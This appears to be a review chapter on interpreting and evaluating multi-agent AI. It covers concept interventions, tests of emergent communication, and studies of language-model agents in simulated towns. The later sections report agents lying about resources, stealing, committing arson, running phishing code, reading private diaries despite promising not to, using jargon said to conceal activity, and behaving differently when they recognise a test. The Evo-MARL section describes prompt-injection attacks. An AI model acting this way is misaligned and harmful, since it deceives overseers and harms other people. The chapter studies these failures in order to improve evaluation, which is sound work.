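An overseer can then overwrite one estimate, leave the others alone and measure how far the reward drops.

Grupen tried this in a cooking game from Melting Pot, in a kitchen with a full set of equipment on each side. In one trained pair, one agent fetched tomatoes and the other handled dishes and soup. In another pair, each agent cooked alone on its own side. When Grupen overwrote everything the agents estimated about their teammates, the first pair's reward collapsed and the second pair's did not change. An evaluator could not have told from the reward alone which pair depended on coordination.

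Grupen overwrote one concept at a time with a fixed value and found that the cooperating agents depended almost entirely on which way their teammate was facing. Because an unnatural value might itself have disrupted the network, Grupen repeated the test with orientations that occur in normal play and got consistent results. When retrained without orientation as a concept, the agents relied on whether their teammate was carrying soup. Grupen thinks such dependence on a single signal is one reason agents fail with new partners. A tester who knows the signal can design a partner that works competently but sends it at the wrong time, for example by facing an unusual way.

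To find agents that contribute nothing, Grupen overwrote each agent's estimates about itself. In one pair, an agent never moved, and disrupting its estimates had no effect on the team's reward. In another, only one agent was productive, but the two shared a workspace, and disruption lowered the reward slightly. The test could misjudge a team in which either of two agents can do the whole job, because disrupting one may not lower the reward, so the tester should also disrupt both at once.

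The interventions can also help identify a new strategy as it appears in training. In a simple two-dimensional version of Capture the Flag, the red team went from losing to dominating within ten recorded episodes. The reward curve showed that something had changed, but not how the team was playing differently. The interventions showed that one red agent depended on its estimates of itself, its home flag and the attacking blue player, which suggested it was a defender. The other depended on its estimates of both flags and all the other players, which suggested it was an attacker. Recordings of the games confirmed both roles.

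### A free rider in Clean Up

The result was less obvious in Clean Up, where an agent has to leave the orchard and clean the river so that apples grow. When Grupen overwrote concepts, the rewards of agents 1 and 2 rose and fell together, and the two agents moved less and came closer to each other. They seemed to have been coordinating.

Grupen checked this by overwriting each agent's concepts one at a time and recording every agent's average reward. A sparse regression then predicted the results of each intervention from the results of as few other interventions as possible, and linked that intervention to the ones used in the prediction. It found no link between agent 1's estimates of agent 2 and agent 2's estimates of agent 1. The strong link was between two of agent 1's own concepts, the nearest pollution and the direction agent 4 was facing.

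Agent 4 regularly ran to the river to clean it, and apples then grew in the part of the orchard it had left. Agent 1 relied on agent 4's cleaning for food, and used agent 4's movements and the state of the river to decide when to go to that part of the orchard and eat. When it misjudged either one, it got in agent 2's way and the two collided by accident, which explains why their rewards fell together.

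The recorded play is essential to this explanation, because a link in the regression means only that two interventions had similar results. In Grupen's example, two agents each earn 1 for pulling the correct one of two levers. If both succeed, agent 1 can earn another 1 by choosing the correct door. Overwriting a concept makes the choice that depends on it random. If agent 2 pulls a random lever, agent 1 reaches the doors half the time and earns 1.5 on average. If agent 1 chooses randomly between two doors, it also averages 1.5. The method links these two interventions, and Grupen infers that agent 1's choice of door depends on agent 2's lever. With ten doors, agent 1 would depend on agent 2 in the same way, but choosing a door at random would earn it only 1.1 on average, so the two results would be less alike.

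### What a bottleneck costs

Grupen reports that policies with a bottleneck performed about as well as ordinary ones in these games. However, someone must choose the concepts and supply their true values during training. A simulator can easily supply these values for positions and objects, but much less easily for something like whether a pedestrian is paying attention. Grupen also leaves memory for future work, whereas Jaderberg and colleagues' agents relied on memory to find their way around unfamiliar maps.

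The concept names can also mislead. Each concept estimate is a number, and the action stage can respond to tiny variations in it, so the estimate of a teammate's position could also carry information about something the designers left off the list. This problem is called concept leakage. Overwriting concepts can reveal only whether agents depend on the named ones. When orientation had no concept of its own, this intervention could not have shown whether the agents were still getting information about it in some other way.

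### Messages that nobody uses

Some agents can send each other messages, and an overseer may hope to learn what a team is doing by reading them. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, and positive listening if a message it receives changes what it does.

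Suppose robot A drives through a junction half the time and waits the other half. It shows a red light before driving and a blue light before waiting. Robot B sees the light and then decides whether to go. The table compares two versions of robot B.

| | B goes after red | B goes after blue | Information about A's action | Influence on B's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B ignores the light** | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
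| **B usually gives way** | 10% | 90% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

In both versions the light predicts A's action perfectly, so an observer who watched only A would call it good communication, even though only the second version of B uses the light.

The test of causal influence, which gives the last column, intervenes on the message. The tester freezes a situation, feeds the receiver each possible message $m$ in turn and records the probability of each action $a$. The influence in that situation is

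$$I = \sum_m p(m) \sum_a p(a \mid m) \log_2 \frac{p(a \mid m)}{p(a)}, \qquad p(a) = \sum_m p(m)\, p(a \mid m),$$

where $p(m)$ is the probability that the sender chooses message $m$ in that situation. The tester then averages $I$ over many situations.

Holding the situation fixed prevents two mistakes. One is to conclude that B is listening to A when both robots are only responding to something they can both see, such as a traffic light. The other is to miss real listening by averaging over different situations. For example, B may need to wait when A goes through a narrow junction, but go when A goes if they are carrying a load together. If both situations are equally common, B goes half the time whether A's message is "go" or "wait", so the pooled data show no relationship even though B responds to every message.

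If A always sends the same message in a given situation, $I$ is zero there, even if B would react strongly to a different message. A tester worried about a faulty or hostile sender should therefore give every possible message equal weight.

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents that exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. A payoff table, visible to both agents and redrawn at random each round, determined their rewards. The researchers used the same kind of information measure, but with natural logarithms, to calculate how much an agent's message revealed about its own next action.

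| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random message replaces the real one before it arrives | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Messages were about as informative when no receiver saw them as when one did, so the agents cannot have learned to send them because they were useful. The messages were informative because the network used the same layers to produce actions and messages. Those layers learned to separate situations by the action they called for, so even untrained message weights produced messages that matched the action. The match almost disappeared when separate networks produced the actions and messages.

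Changing a message hardly affected the receiver. The measured influence was within 2 percent of its minimum in 89 percent of games with two actions and 99.9 percent of games with eight. A classifier that predicted one agent's action from the other agent's inputs did about as well without the message, because the payoff tables already contained the information.

An overseer can still use such messages to predict what the sender will do. But they are not evidence of an agreement between the agents, and blocking the channel would not end one. Lowe and colleagues also warn against testing a channel by switching it off in trained agents, since a network may fail only because the input is unfamiliar. They recommend training one group with the channel and another without it.

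Later work builds on this distinction. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) repeats that a receiver may ignore even informative messages. Under the original definition of positive listening, a receiver counts as listening if even one message changes its behaviour. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls this a relatively weak requirement and adds a stricter version.

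Agents can also influence each other without a communication channel. Grupen trained pursuers to catch an evader twice as fast as they were, and measured how much information one pursuer's action gave about another's next action. The average was 0.375 bits per step, compared with at most 0.15 for rival methods. Grupen takes this as evidence that the pursuers signal through their positions. However, the pursuers were all chasing the same evader, which could also make their actions correlate. A tester could separate the two explanations by moving one pursuer in the simulator, keeping the evader where it is, and checking whether the other pursuers change course.

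### Copying a team into decision trees

Another approach replaces the network with a decision tree, which people can read. The tree chooses an action through a series of simple questions, such as "Is the nearest landmark to the left?" In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extract such trees from trained teams in two ways. IVIPER makes each agent's tree separately, while MAVIPER trains the trees together to capture coordination. In three simulated environments, both methods generally did better than the alternatives, and the MAVIPER teams were better coordinated than the IVIPER teams.

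These results are about how well the trees perform. Someone who wants to use a tree to explain the network also needs to know its fidelity, which is how often the two choose the same action:

$$F = P_{o \sim D}\left[\text{tree}(o) = \text{network}(o)\right].$$

Here $D$ is the set of situations in which the tester compares the tree with the network, and the result depends heavily on this choice. A tree that agrees with the network in 99 percent of situations may disagree in the 1 percent where a collision is possible. $D$ should therefore include emergencies and unfamiliar co-players, and the tester should report the agreement for each separately.

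Fidelity also falls as the team grows. If five trees each match their networks 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all five match at once only 77 percent of the time. One wrong action can take the team into situations where nobody has compared the trees with the networks.

A developer can avoid the problem by deploying the trees instead of the networks. Overseers would then read the rules that actually control the robots, much as the auditors of the pricing algorithms could inspect every cell of a small table. The trees' fidelity to the networks would no longer matter, only whether the trees perform well enough. However, a tree with thousands of branches may be no easier to understand than a network.

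### Testing explanations on people

Few studies of teams of agents have tested whether such tools help people. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, recruited 116 people through university mailing lists and asked them about simulated rescue robots. The robots had to rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and fight a fire, and some of these tasks needed two robots.

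Boggess and colleagues first simplified the trained policy by describing each state with a few yes-or-no features, such as whether a robot had detected the victim, and counting how often one state led to another. For three robots, this gave 63 states and 577 transitions, too many to show people. They therefore found the most probable path from start to finish and drew a chart showing which robots completed each task and in what order. For comparison, participants also saw an animation of the same kind of path.

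Each participant answered two questions with the chart and two with the animation, such as which robots are needed to remove an obstacle. On average, they answered 1.8 correctly with the chart and 0.9 with the animation.

The other part of the study tested written answers to questions about the robots, such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?" An existing method, designed for single agents and adapted for this task, gave answers that included irrelevant facts about the fire and the obstacle and left out the ground vehicle that has to help. Boggess and colleagues' method uses knowledge of the task to keep only the relevant robots and features. People got 5.2 of 6 questions right with the filtered answers and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. Filtering also made the method fast enough to answer questions about 19 warehouse robots within four seconds, while the unfiltered method sometimes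 ran for an hour without finishing.

The published statistics appear to treat every answer as independent, although each person gave several, so they overstate the precision. But the differences are large, so correcting this would probably not change the conclusion.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extends this line of work to agents that act separately. It reports two user studies, one of which tested summaries with 20 participants. Each participant used both the new summaries and a baseline of side-by-side diagrams, one for each agent. The researchers again measured how well people answered questions and how they rated the summaries.

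### Understanding, trust and catching faults

Participants in the study by Boggess and colleagues also rated the explanations for qualities such as satisfaction, reliability and trust. They answered twice as many questions correctly with the charts as with the animations, but the ratings differed significantly only for completeness. People who understand a team better may therefore not trust it more, and a trust rating is a poor substitute for a test of understanding. The filtered written answers raised every rating, including trust. But all the participants were judging robots that did their job, so the study cannot show whether trust would have fallen if the robots had been dangerous.

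Even a good score on the questions is limited evidence about safety, because many of the questions asked what the explanation implied in a given situation. If the explanation omits a hazard, a participant can answer every question correctly without learning about it.

Both of Boggess and colleagues' methods can leave out a hazard. The chart shows only the most probable path. If a team takes the most likely step 90 percent of the time at each of eight steps, it follows the whole path in only 43 percent of runs, and the chart would not show a collision that happens in one run in fifty. The filter makes explanations easier to read by removing features that the designers consider irrelevant. Suppose a drone had wrongly learned to rescue victims only when no fire is in view. The filter would delete the fire from the explanation, and with it the evidence of the fault, because nobody expects fire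 to matter to a rescue.

People's ability to detect unsafe teams needs its own test, as a hypothetical example shows. An inspector examines 100 robot teams, 10 of them unsafe, first without an explanation tool and then with one that makes every team look more reasonable.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Teams approved | 76 | 88 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 84 |
| Unsafe teams approved | 4 | 7 |

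With the tool, the inspector trusts more teams. Because most teams are safe, more of the inspector's decisions are correct, but the inspector also approves nearly twice as many unsafe teams. If a study reported only trust or overall accuracy, the tool would look like a success.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can help people catch faults. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports that its concept-based agents helped the researchers find a previously unknown misalignment. However, the researchers were experts examining their own system, and the method was not designed for teams of agents. Explanations can also mislead people. Yan and colleagues gave volunteers descriptions of how their Diplomacy model had changed, and one of the descriptions misled the volunteers.

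### What oversight requires of a tool

An overseer has to decide whether to deploy, stop or repair a team, so a tool should be judged by whether it improves that decision. As with source tracing, experimenters could plant known faults, such as a robot that ignores people or a free rider, and compare inspectors with and without the tool. They would also need to include teams without faults, count missed faults and false alarms separately, and record how long each inspection took. Some of the faults should appear only with unfamiliar co-players.

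A tool's explanations should also pass an intervention test like the one for the warehouse robot, in the situations where the overseer plans to rely on them. They should pass it again after each round of training, because an explanation of the old policy could be wrong about the new one. Grupen's agents, for example, switched from one signal to another when retrained.

Probes, concept interventions and source tracing all need access to the agents' networks. Boggess and colleagues' summaries need only recorded behaviour and a list of features, so they are easier to obtain, but they can cover only what the agents did in the recordings.

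The tool should also do better than watching the agents play. Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional game testers to look for weaknesses in a pair of their Capture the Flag agents on one complicated map. The testers played exploratory games, mapped the routes the agents preferred and planned how to avoid them. After six hours they were winning consistently, though they won only 25 percent of games when the map changed every game. They found the weakness on the fixed map without looking inside the agents, so a useful experiment would measure whether people with interpretability tools find it in less than six hours.

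## Language-model agents in simulated societies

The testers who beat the Capture the Flag agents had to work out the agents' habits by watching them play. Language-model agents write messages, plans and diaries in ordinary words, which may make them easier to oversee, although their words may not match their actions. In one experiment described below, agents fell for a scam that they had correctly identified.

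These agents also learn differently from those in the earlier cases. A developer usually trains a language model separately, partly by reinforcement learning, and not with the co-players it will later meet. Its weights then stay fixed while it works among other agents, and it adapts through conversation and stored notes. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $o_t$ for the agent's current observation and $m_t$ for its memory, each step has the form

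$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid o_t, m_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = f(m_t, o_t, a_t).$$

Experience changes the agent's memory $m$ but not its weights $\theta$. A driving agent of this kind could record that oncoming cars keep right on a certain road, then keep right there the next day. A tester therefore has to save the agent's memory as well as its weights to reproduce a failure. A test that starts with an empty memory covers only the beginning of the agent's deployment.

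### Training a team to resist attacks

Some researchers train language-model agents jointly. In *Evo-MARL*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a chain of three agents. The first analyses a problem, the second solves it and the third checks the answer. All three share one network and differ only in their role instructions. The training is meant to stop a harmful instruction planted in one agent's output from passing down the chain.

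In each training episode, the researchers pick an agent at random and insert an attack prompt into its response and into the response of every agent after it. The agents get a reward of 1 if the chain's final answer is safe and another 0.5 if it is correct, with corresponding penalties if it is unsafe or wrong. The learning method samples several answers to the same question and makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely. A program improves the attacks without reinforcement learning by mutating and recombining the prompts and keeping the most successful ones.

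The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded in three collections of test attacks, and the percentage of maths problems solved. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Agents | JailBreakV | HarmBench | MultiJail | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, untrained | 22.6% | 69% | 17% | 43% |
| 1.5 billion, trained | 17.4% | 48% | 13% | 48% |
| 3 billion, untrained | 51.7% | 76% | 43% | 57% |
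| 3 billion, trained | 46.5% | 68% | 36% | 60% |
| 7 billion, untrained | 24.0% | 36% | 44% | 65% |

Attacks succeeded less often after training in all six comparisons. The largest drop was 21 percentage points, but nearly half of the attacks in that comparison still worked. The smaller model solved five more maths problems out of 100 after training, which could be chance. Pan and colleagues point out that the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model was safer than the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three collections. But the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model was already safer on the same two, so the training does not explain that result. A very small model may just be worse at producing harmful answers.

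The comparison is between trained and untrained teams, so it can't show whether training the agents together works better than training each one alone. Agents that share a network may also share its weaknesses, in which case an attack that fools one agent could fool the next two. The test attacks also came from fixed collections. A harder test would be to freeze the trained team and evolve new attacks against it, as the Go experiments showed.

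### Five towns in May 2026

Most language-model agents will interact with co-players they were not trained with, sometimes for weeks. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI-agent start-up Emergence AI, examined this by placing ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. In each of four towns, all the agents used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini). The fifth town mixed all four models.

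The towns had the same map, roles, rules and starting resources. The agents had more than 120 tools for moving, talking, publishing, voting and paying each other, and also for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings. They needed credits to recharge their energy, and they died if it ran out. A proposal with 70 percent support could change the town's constitution or remove an agent.

The crime counts below come from the company's announcement, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the other figures mostly from Akkil and colleagues.

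| Town | Agents alive at the end | Punches, thefts and arsons | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |
| Grok | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 0 |

Some of the company's figures are inconsistent. The paper counts 237 violations in the mixed town, not 352, and gives one agent's arsons as 28 in one place and 56 in another. These discrepancies hardly affect the broad outcomes, but they are a reason to distrust small differences between rates.

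The researchers looked for deception by having another language model label all 70,489 actions and then checking its labels against the towns' records. Most commonly, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits and was about to shut down when the ledger showed that it still had some. The Claude agents had the most confirmed cases although they had committed no crimes, so a test that counted only crimes would have found no problem in their town. However, a lie told to five neighbours counts as five deceptions, and towns that die early have less time to accumulate cases. The Grok town had four cases in about four days and the Claude town had 18 in 15 days, so both averaged roughly one a day.

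The prompts also make the crime counts harder to interpret. Each agent had a need for "influence", which it could satisfy by writing good blog posts or by asserting dominance physically. The prompt listed punching as an example and, in the next sentence, called violence criminal. The conflict mediator was told to "manufacture productive conflict", using physical confrontations among other means. The arson tool's description called arson an extreme crime, to be used only if "your character" was driven to destruction, revenge or chaos. The counts therefore partly measure how each model handled contradictory instructions, and whether it took them as an invitation to role-play. The models responded very differently to the same text, which is useful to know, but a business would be unlikely to give its agents such instructions.

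### One Claude agent's three violations

Claude agents that had been peaceful among themselves turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed town. Emergence AI concludes from this that safety is a property of the whole ecosystem, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

The mixed town had only two Claude agents, Lovely and Kade. Lovely committed no violations, and Kade committed three in 4,122 actions. By day 10, a Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home and the town library. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The Claude agents' combined violation rate was 0.04 percent, about a hundredth of the Gemini agents' rate in the same town.

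Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. Retaliation explains the episode at least as well. Kade stole only from the agent that had burned its home, whereas an agent that had come to accept theft might have stolen from others too. Kade may have had the same disposition in both towns but been provoked in only one, since nobody committed arson in the Claude-only town. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a Claude agent there would have reacted to arson.

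Chance is also hard to rule out. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude-only town. If the other nine agents there were about as active, Claude agents took about 18,260 actions in that town, compared with 8,168 in the mixed one. If they lose their restraint at the same rate per action in both towns, a single episode would have about a 31 percent chance of falling in the mixed town (8,168 / (8,168 + 18,260)).

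The Grok agents changed far more, and for the better, with a violation rate of 4.6 percent among themselves and 0.4 percent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues think the town's "low-violation majority" may have restrained them, but elsewhere they say the Claude agents lived among a "high-violation majority" in the same town. In fact, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations. The majority's influence doesn't predict much if the researchers can describe the same majority either way. A simpler possibility is that three Grok agents among ten had fewer chances to provoke each other, since violence in the Grok town spread through chains of retaliation.

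An agent's model also explains only part of its behavior. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had violation rates of 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 percent. They had different roles, and in that town each role was always paired with the same model. Swapping models between roles in further runs would help separate the effects of model and role.

The emergency-vehicle experiment by Hammond and colleagues is better evidence that mixing agents can cause failures, because they ran each condition 40 times and themselves introduced the conflict between the traffic rules.

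Emergence AI could run a similar experiment on Kade, because its platform stores every agent's memory. Researchers could restore the mixed town to a point before the first fire at Kade's home and run it many times, with the fires in only half of the runs. They could then stage the same fires in the Claude-only town. If Kade steals after the fires in both towns, its neighbours' norms are not needed to explain the thefts.

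### What one run can support

Akkil and colleagues say they ran each May town several times and that the numbers varied but the broad outcome stayed the same. They publish one run per town, which they chose as representative, but do not report how many runs they did or how much the results varied.

One run shows that a town of ten Grok agents can destroy itself in four days, but not how often this happens. The sample size is the number of towns, not the thousands of actions in each run, because the agents react to each other. In the Grok town, a punch on the first day led to an immediate counter-punch, and theft and threats followed within about 90 minutes. If the first hour had been slightly different, the town might have developed differently.

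The calculation for failure-free driving also applies when every run fails. If all $k$ runs of a town end in collapse, the lowest collapse probability compatible with this record is the $p$ for which $p^k = 0.05$. That is 5 percent for one run, 37 percent for three and 74 percent for ten. Readers therefore need the exact number of runs, because "several" could be fairly weak or quite strong evidence.

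Akkil and colleagues also think it may be possible to predict how a town will end from its first week, because the towns' crime counts had already diverged by then. But they noticed this after they knew how each town had ended. A proper test would record a forecast for each new run after a few days and compare it with the outcome. Runs are hard to repeat exactly because companies withdraw old models and because the agents read live news and the internet, although the researchers can switch these feeds off.

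Akkil and colleagues are more cautious than the company's publicity. They make no statistical claims about which model is best, and they note that they mostly used cheaper versions of the models. According to the business news site Verdict, the company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, said that "no amount of model-level guardrails" can keep such systems predictable. He favours a separate safety layer that uses formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system obeys its rules. The May study did not test such a layer, because every town had the same tools and the same restrictions on them. Running the towns again with a layer that blocks theft and arson would show what it prevents and whether the agents find other ways to do harm.

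### Three staged attacks in September

The company's second study, published in September 2026, added planned disturbances. Eight towns of ten agents each started from identical conditions on 29 June, according to a Hungarian news report, Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026). Seven towns used a single model each: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Mistral Medium 3.5. The eighth used a mix of models. Barkley's *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (2026) describes a single 16-day trial with seven towns, perhaps leaving out the mixed one.

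On day 4, the researchers sent the agents phishing messages that promised free credits and included code to run. In the Gemini town, one agent used the code to raise its own balance. Three days later it burned down the bank, reasoning that this would create new money, much as the attackers' page had suggested. Another resident had identified the attack within minutes, and the town had received a warning. That resident later copied the attackers' style to trick others out of money. In the Mistral town, three agents saved the malicious code in their long-term notes as useful technical documentation. No town removed the traces of the attack, so agents could come across them again.

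The second disturbance, on day 10, was a false notice that human lawmakers were planning to shut down leading AI projects, including the towns. Agents in every town reacted before checking it. In the DeepSeek town, an agent confirmed after 2 hours and 45 minutes that no such law existed. Over the next five days, the town's agents still referred to the shutdown as a real threat more than 500 times, and 56 of those references came from the agent that had published the correction.

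On day 13, agents gained a search tool that let them read each other's private diaries, and they were told plainly that it came from a security breach. Nine Gemini agents ran 185 searches in total, 140 of them by a single agent. One Qwen agent said it would not read other agents' diaries, then read them six times. No GPT agent read another agent's diary.

An overseer who read only the warning in the Gemini town, or the Qwen agent's promise, would have expected safe behaviour. According to Qubit, the company concludes that the surrounding system should block dangerous actions instead of relying on an agent's judgement. The company sells services built on this idea, but the idea is sensible, because a block on running code from strangers works whether or not an agent recognises the scam, much as the braking shield protected robots whatever their policies chose.

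Staging the same event in every town is better than waiting for problems to arise. But all the towns went through the three events in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of the false notice from the after-effects of the phishing. An undisturbed copy of each town would have shown how much would have changed without the events. The May and September results are not comparable, because the company changed both the models and the events.

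Agents in every town also developed their own jargon. In the GPT town, a "clean null" meant a check that found nothing. Barkley reports that human observers found the agents' language hard to understand and that, according to the researchers, agents tried to conceal their activities. Jargon alone is poor evidence of concealment, since people who work together also shorten phrases they use often. But it can still cause an overseer who searches for ordinary words to miss relevant messages, so monitors need testing on messages from late in a run.

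### Which failures evaluators look for

Emergence AI's towns mostly test for conflict. One survey screened 500 search results for evaluations of several language-model agents and kept 32 papers. Of these, 26 tested for miscoordination, about half for conflict and only 5 for collusion. Some tested for more than one.

All five collusion evaluations used party games. Three were based on Avalon or Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to eliminate or outwit the others, and two on word-guessing games. Such games can show that agents are able to keep a secret or coordinate against others, but they are poor evidence of whether agents would do so at work, because the rules require players to deceive. The survey also found that few papers dealt with the dangers AI companies usually plan for. Three measured persuasion, one the ability to operate autonomously, and one AI research skills,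 while none covered cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The survey used a language model for the first selection and a single author for the sorting, so it may have missed some work. Its search terms favoured papers described as evaluations or benchmarks, and might have missed a market experiment like Lee's, with language-model sellers. The imbalance of 26 to 5 is still large.

Akkil and colleagues provide a rare check for collusion outside a party game. They searched for bought votes and bribes, and compared what agents said with the records of votes and payments. In the Grok town alone, agents made about 25 offers to trade favours or credits for votes, and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, the records confirmed only two vote trades, one of which ended with the recipient returning the money, and no completed bribes. A safety report should give the number of offers as well as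 the number of completed deals. Conversations alone would suggest widespread corruption, but counting only completed deals would miss how often agents proposed them, and agents that keep making offers may eventually find a willing partner.

### Agents that may recognise a test

A language model can often detect a simulation from its wording, whereas a pricing algorithm that sees only last period's prices cannot distinguish a simulated market from a real one with the same prices. *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, cites a review of 576 simulations in which 65.2 percent of models could guess the purpose of the study. Some of the group behaviour disappeared or reversed when the reviewers ran the simulations again.

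Emergence AI's agents had plenty of clues that they were in a simulation. Their prompts named the simulation and included the phrase "your character" in the arson tool's description. Emergence AI says that one agent in the May study began treating the human operators as experimental subjects, testing whether its public posts could change their perceptions.

An agent that recognises a test may behave no differently, or it may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. Suppose an agent steals at 1 percent of opportunities when it believes the victims are real, and recognises 90 percent of tests. If it never steals when it recognises a test, the measured rate is 0.1 percent, a tenth of the true rate. If it treats the tests it recognises as games and steals at 10 percent of opportunities, the measured rate is 9.1 percent. A tester who doesn't know whether recognising a test makes the agent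 steal more or less can't correct the measured rate.

To find out whether suspecting a test changes an agent's behaviour, testers could run the same town with prompts that call it a simulation, prompts that present it as real and prompts that leave the question open, with many runs of each. Intervening in this way is again better than asking the agent whether it thinks it is in a test, because it may recognise a test and behave normally. If the theft rate stays the same across the prompts, the wording probably matters little, and if it changes, testers can see which wording raises or lowers it. No prompt can hide some other clues that the town is a test, such as a tool for burning down a building.

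Huxiu describes a trial with real users in California in June 2026, in which 239 residents each had an agent that looked for people they might like to meet. Over four weeks the agents proposed 572 meetings, and both sides accepted 147. The agents also made up information in personal introductions. A developer could first run such agents in a simulation, record how often they invent facts, and compare that rate with the rate in a trial with real residents.

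Testers need to check even the assumption that a simulation is separate from the outside world. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, an incident that Barkley also mentions.
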